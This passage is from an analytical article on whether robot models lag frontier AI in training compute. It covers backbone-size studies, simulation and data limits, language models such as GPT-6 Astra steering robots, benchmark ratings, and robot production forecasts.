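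Under the assumptions used above, training a 10.5-billion-parameter model on 300 years of video would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 26 times as much as Xiaomi's recordings would take, but still about 140 times below the frontier trend. Rhoda's results suggest that video pretraining reduces the need for robot data, but they don't show how much more successful a robot would be if the company used ten times as much compute on video.

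### Would a larger backbone help?

Using a much larger vision-language model (VLM) as the backbone would also raise a robot model's compute, but Michael argues that the VLM is typically not the bottleneck, because small ones already work well enough and other parts of the system handle the detailed movements. Michael also observes that new frontier models have had no dramatic effect on robotics so far, although future ones might.

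Yu and colleagues tested this question directly in November 2026. They compared six backbones with 2 to 552 billion parameters and froze each one, so that robot training could not change it. They trained the same kind of action network on top of each, from the same starting point and with the same robot data.

The largest backbone had the highest average success on all four simulated benchmarks. Its biggest advantage was on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects and surroundings after training. It succeeded in 45.1% of attempts, compared with at most 31.3% for the others. It also needed less robot data. On one set of tasks, it reached 87.8% success with 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter backbone reached 85.6% with 50.

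Part of that advantage came from the short training schedule. With five demonstrations per task, the large backbone initially led the small one by 38 percentage points, but training both for four times as long cut the lead to 10 points. More robot-specific compute therefore made up for much of the difference between the backbones on these tasks, though less of it on longer tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from model size. On LIBERO-PRO, success did not rise consistently between 2 and 32 billion parameters. It fell from 29.3% to 22.8% in the Qwen3-VL family, while in the Cosmos-Reason2 family it rose from 23.3% at 2 billion to 31.3% at 8 billion, then fell to 30.1% at 32 billion. Only DeepSeek's model did clearly better, but it also differs from the others in pretraining and architecture, and it received more than twice as many input tokens in the timing tests. Any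 of these differences could have contributed.

The test on a real robot is intriguing but small. A two-armed robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it into a power strip. With the charger near its usual position, the version with the 552-billion-parameter backbone succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the 2-billion-parameter version in 4 of 10. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. Each version was also trained only once, so some of the difference could come from chance in training.

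The large and small backbones had almost identical prediction errors, at 0.0094 and 0.0095, so prediction error did not reflect the difference in their success. All the failures happened while the robot was trying to insert the plug, after it had found and grasped the charger. This suggests that a better VLM helps with more than understanding instructions and recognising objects.

A third version used the much smaller backbone of π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had already trained on large amounts of robot data. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. When the researchers moved the charger or the power strip, it succeeded in 7 of 15, compared with 8 of 15 for the 552-billion-parameter backbone. On this task, earlier training on robot data let a small backbone do almost as well as one more than 100 times its size.

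## What does the gap imply for forecasts of robotics progress?

The compute gap alone does not show how quickly robots will improve. It suggests fast progress if developers can soon use far more compute, but it matters little if the supply of robot data limits progress. Developers can also benefit from the compute already used to train language models by having those models direct robots. In tests since September 2026, this has worked surprisingly well on some tasks, but it is still slow, expensive and unreliable.

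### Could robot models suddenly catch up?

If Epoch AI is right that robot developers cannot yet make good use of the compute available to them, there is a compute overhang. Once the limits on data and hardware eased, developers could train a robot model with about 100 times as much compute on existing chips. An increase of that size would take about three years at the past growth rate, but with an overhang it could happen within one generation of models. In that case, a forecast based on the past trend would underestimate the growth in training compute.

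Simulation is one way to ease the data limit. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow the path of language models, which were trained first to imitate text from the web, then to imitate curated examples, and later with reinforcement learning. Robot developers are still at the imitation stage and have no equivalent of the web to draw on. Imitation also leaves robots unreliable, and people cannot keep correcting their mistakes for every new task. Vedder therefore expects large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulations modelled on real scenes.

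Simulation would turn compute into robot experience. Skild AI reported that robots played soccer in the real world after more than 140 years of simulated practice, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). That is about 1.2 million hours, more than four times the hours of recordings used to train GEN-0. But playing soccer is very different from handling delicate objects. Michael points out that friction is hard to simulate accurately, so developers usually also need real-world data for tasks that depend on careful contact.

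The overhang argument also depends on much more compute making robots much better. According to Sartor and Thompson's median result for compute, a 100-fold increase alone would cut the failure rate by only 38%, so a robot that fails half the time would still fail 31% of the time. Their figure comes from very small training runs, and developers would probably add data too, so the real gain could be larger. Still, closing the compute gap would not necessarily bring a comparable jump in ability.

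### Does robot data set the pace?

If robot data is the main limit, developers will use more compute only as their data grows, so forecasters can learn little from compute trends that they couldn't learn from the data. They would do better to track the hours of robot data and, above all, transfer, which is how well a robot handles objects, places and tasks that were not in its training.

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence for individual industrial, household and navigation tasks. They found that developers rarely demonstrated transfer to unfamiliar objects or settings, and they called transfer the main bottleneck. For example, Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door, but didn't show it opening locks it hadn't practised on. Laundry folding and tidying were exceptions, because the company's models also did these tasks in unfamiliar homes.

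On this view, robots will spread task by task, starting in places that people can arrange to suit the robots. Amazon's Vulcan arm already picks items of varying weight and fragility in warehouses. Robots will take longer to spread to homes and construction sites because these change constantly.

More data can still let robots do more than experts expect. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence got robots to do both by training on more demonstrations. Rivière and Denain report that the company collected less than nine hours of data for most of the challenge tasks, although average reliability was only about 52%.

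Improving transfer to unfamiliar tasks by adding data looks much harder. Sartor and Thompson's results imply that halving failures on such tasks takes about 460 times as much data. At 10,000 hours a week, expanding GEN-0's dataset by that factor would take about 240 years. Getting there sooner would require either much faster collection or models that learn more from each hour of data.

The view that data sets the pace of robotics progress is weakest where it assumes that physical skill must come mainly from robot recordings. A model that has already learned a great deal about objects and space from other data may need far fewer recordings.

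### Can robots borrow a language model's compute?

In August 2026 Michael suggested that frontier models could bypass the usual path of robotics scaling. Above some level of ability, they might control robots themselves or direct smaller robot models. They could also help researchers build realistic simulations or recover robot actions from existing video. Any of these could cause a jump that scaling laws for robot models would not predict. Michael gave no date and thought it quite possible that robots would need much more real-world data anyway.

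The evidence at the time was weak. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested several language models on steering a simulated arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received new images and force readings, and the simulation paused while the model worked out the next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none.

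The language models did much better when they supervised a VLA that proposed the movements. Even then, the combination usually did worse than the VLA alone, although the strongest language models helped with tasks that the VLA could not do by itself. Legged robots were harder still, because keeping one upright would take about 83 commands a second and the language models could give a command only every few seconds.

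OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within weeks, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra chose each position for the grippers, and ordinary planning software moved the arms there. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, reached 19.3%.

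The comparison slightly favoured Astra because it received written descriptions of the tasks and the robot models did not. Its abilities were also very uneven. It arranged digits to form the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while no robot model exceeded 5%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2%, compared with 79% for the best robot model. On the tasks that demanded precision, it averaged 4%, against 17% for DM0.5.

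The compute spent on general-purpose training does not by itself explain Astra's success. GPT-5.5, an earlier general-purpose model from OpenAI, succeeded in only 0.9% of trials with the same controls. Vedder attributes the improvement to the robot recordings and first-person video of people that OpenAI used in Astra's pretraining. If that is right, robot data still mattered, but it may have helped more because it was part of a much larger training effort.

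### Combining a frontier model with a robot model

A frontier model can share control of a robot with a robot model. In September 2026 the robotics company Galbot paired GPT-6 Astra with the robot model π0.5 (Galbot Team, 2026, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*). π0.5 proposed a series of movements, and Astra either approved the first few or replaced them with a short correction.

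On ten RoboDojo tasks, π0.5 and Astra together succeeded in 48% of trials, and Astra alone in 26%. Published results for π0.5 alone imply about 16% on the same mix of tasks. π0.5 supplied 86% of the pair's movements, so fairly few corrections from Astra made a large difference. But the researchers chose most of the tasks because π0.5 did badly on them, which left Astra more room to help.

The arrangement also depends on a suitable robot model. On RoboLab, which consists mainly of picking up and placing objects with one arm, Astra succeeded in 98% of trials alone and 92% with π0.5. The robot model had not been trained on those tasks and succeeded in only 36% of trials alone.

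Speed was a much bigger problem. In a walking test, 30 seconds of simulated movement took 250 calls to Astra, averaging about 40 seconds each. The simulation had to keep pausing for these calls, which took nearly three hours in total. None of the five attempts reached the goal.

### How much depends on the software around the model?

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) soon improved Astra's results without retraining it, by changing only the software that connected it to the simulated robot. The new software let Astra keep every image from the attempt and run code to calculate positions. It also gave Astra estimates of distance and stopped each movement after less than a second so that Astra could look again. Astra's score on RoboDojo, which gives partial credit, rose from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100, at a cost of about $12.50 per attempt.

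*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) reports that Astra's success rate on RoboDojo rose to 81.9% when it was given demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps. Much of the gain came from letting it detect mistakes and try again. This worked less well on real robots because safety and mechanical limits restrict repeated attempts. Demonstrations for a new task are also expensive to collect.

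These gains required no additional training compute. A forecast based only on the compute used to train Astra would have missed a large improvement that came within a few months.

Newer models have improved on real robots too. The robotics company XDOF tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. The average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

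Other tests from November show that these abilities remain uneven. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 61 of 100 trials. It had perfect scores for playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But all the models tested put a combined total of only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 trials, and none finished loading the laundry. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, which covers jobs such as making coffee and bubble tea, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

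In Williams (2026), *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model may handle both reasoning and movement, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on a robot, so a robot would probably need a small local model in case its connection failed.

### How fast are language models improving at robot control?

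On November 23, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and second in an index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated robot model. The index comes from the company Playground, which describes the results in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). It combines results from several benchmarks into ratings, much as chess ratings combine results from many games. A difference in ratings converts into odds:

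odds of scoring higher on the same benchmark = 10^(rating lead ÷ 400)

| Rating lead | Odds | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2051, about 800 points above π0, the leader in October 2024. It would therefore almost always score higher than π0 on the same benchmark. That doesn't mean it succeeds at 99% of tasks or is 100 times as capable, because a robot that succeeds 6% of the time also scores higher than one that succeeds 5% of the time.

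The leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. The faster rate is based on very few models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points within eight days, roughly three-quarters of the gain over three months. Dedicated robot models kept improving at the slower rate.

Playground believes the jump happened because AI companies now train their models specifically for robot use. Its evidence is indirect. Language models that are better at coding usually control robots better, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than expected from its coding scores. Playground acknowledges that public results are not enough to identify the cause. It sells evaluations of robot models, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to rapid progress.

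Absolute performance is much less impressive than the ratings. On the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, the best language model fully finished about one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in model usage, including failed attempts.

Playground projects that if the pace since September continues for a year, the leading system will finish nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for about $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. The projected cost falls only because fewer attempts fail. An attempt already costs about $12 and takes about three minutes, so even the faster projection implies roughly $240 per hour of robot work. Cheaper or faster models would lower that figure.

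### Does a compute gap still exist?

Under Epoch AI's counting rule, there is no compute gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and a robot it steers, just as there was none between PaLM and PaLM-SayCan in 2022. But PaLM only chose the robot's next skill, whereas Astra can directly set the gripper's position.

Adding a robot model to a frontier language model barely changes the total training compute. If the frontier model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, π0.5 would add less than 0.1%. Galbot's combined system would therefore count as a frontier-scale robot controller, even though π0.5 generated most of its movements.

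The gap of about 100 times now applies to dedicated robot models but not to the best available robot controller. It still helps measure how far developers have scaled up models that run quickly and close to the robot. But a forecaster who used it to predict the best robot performance would have missed Astra's lead, which did not require a larger dedicated robot model.

### What can't training compute forecast?

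Reliability depends on the task and its surroundings as well as the model. Rivière and Denain found that some warehouse robots exceeded 99% reliability on simple, well-controlled work. They also estimated that robots able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could have a large consumer market, even at around $20,000 each. GPT-6.2 Astra's 41% on XDOF's tasks is far below either level.

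Training compute doesn't determine speed or running cost either. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but did not consider this the main obstacle to deployment, because a robot can work for 20 hours a day. That argument is weaker for language models, which can take minutes to do a short task and cost money on every attempt. More training could reduce failures, but a larger model may be slower and cost more to run.

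Robot production could limit deployment even if controllers become excellent. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that let small motors move heavy limbs, would limit production to about 500,000 a year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

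If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. A sudden improvement in robot models could therefore take years to affect most physical work.

### What do published forecasts rely on?

Playground bases its projections on benchmark ratings, while Denain and Rivière base theirs on factories, components and past surges in production. Neither uses the compute gap to predict a date. Michael's argument is more closely related to the gap, but it is about what frontier models might be able to do and does not depend on the gap's size.

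The forecasting platform Metaculus hosts a series of robotics questions developed with Epoch AI. Its forecasters currently estimate that general-purpose robots will become able to build a small house on their own in August 2032, though only 16 people have contributed. On a separate question, Metaculus gives a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks will cost less than $20,000 by 2030. The main reasons listed for that forecast include progress in learning from video, Chinese government support and falling robot prices, but not training compute.
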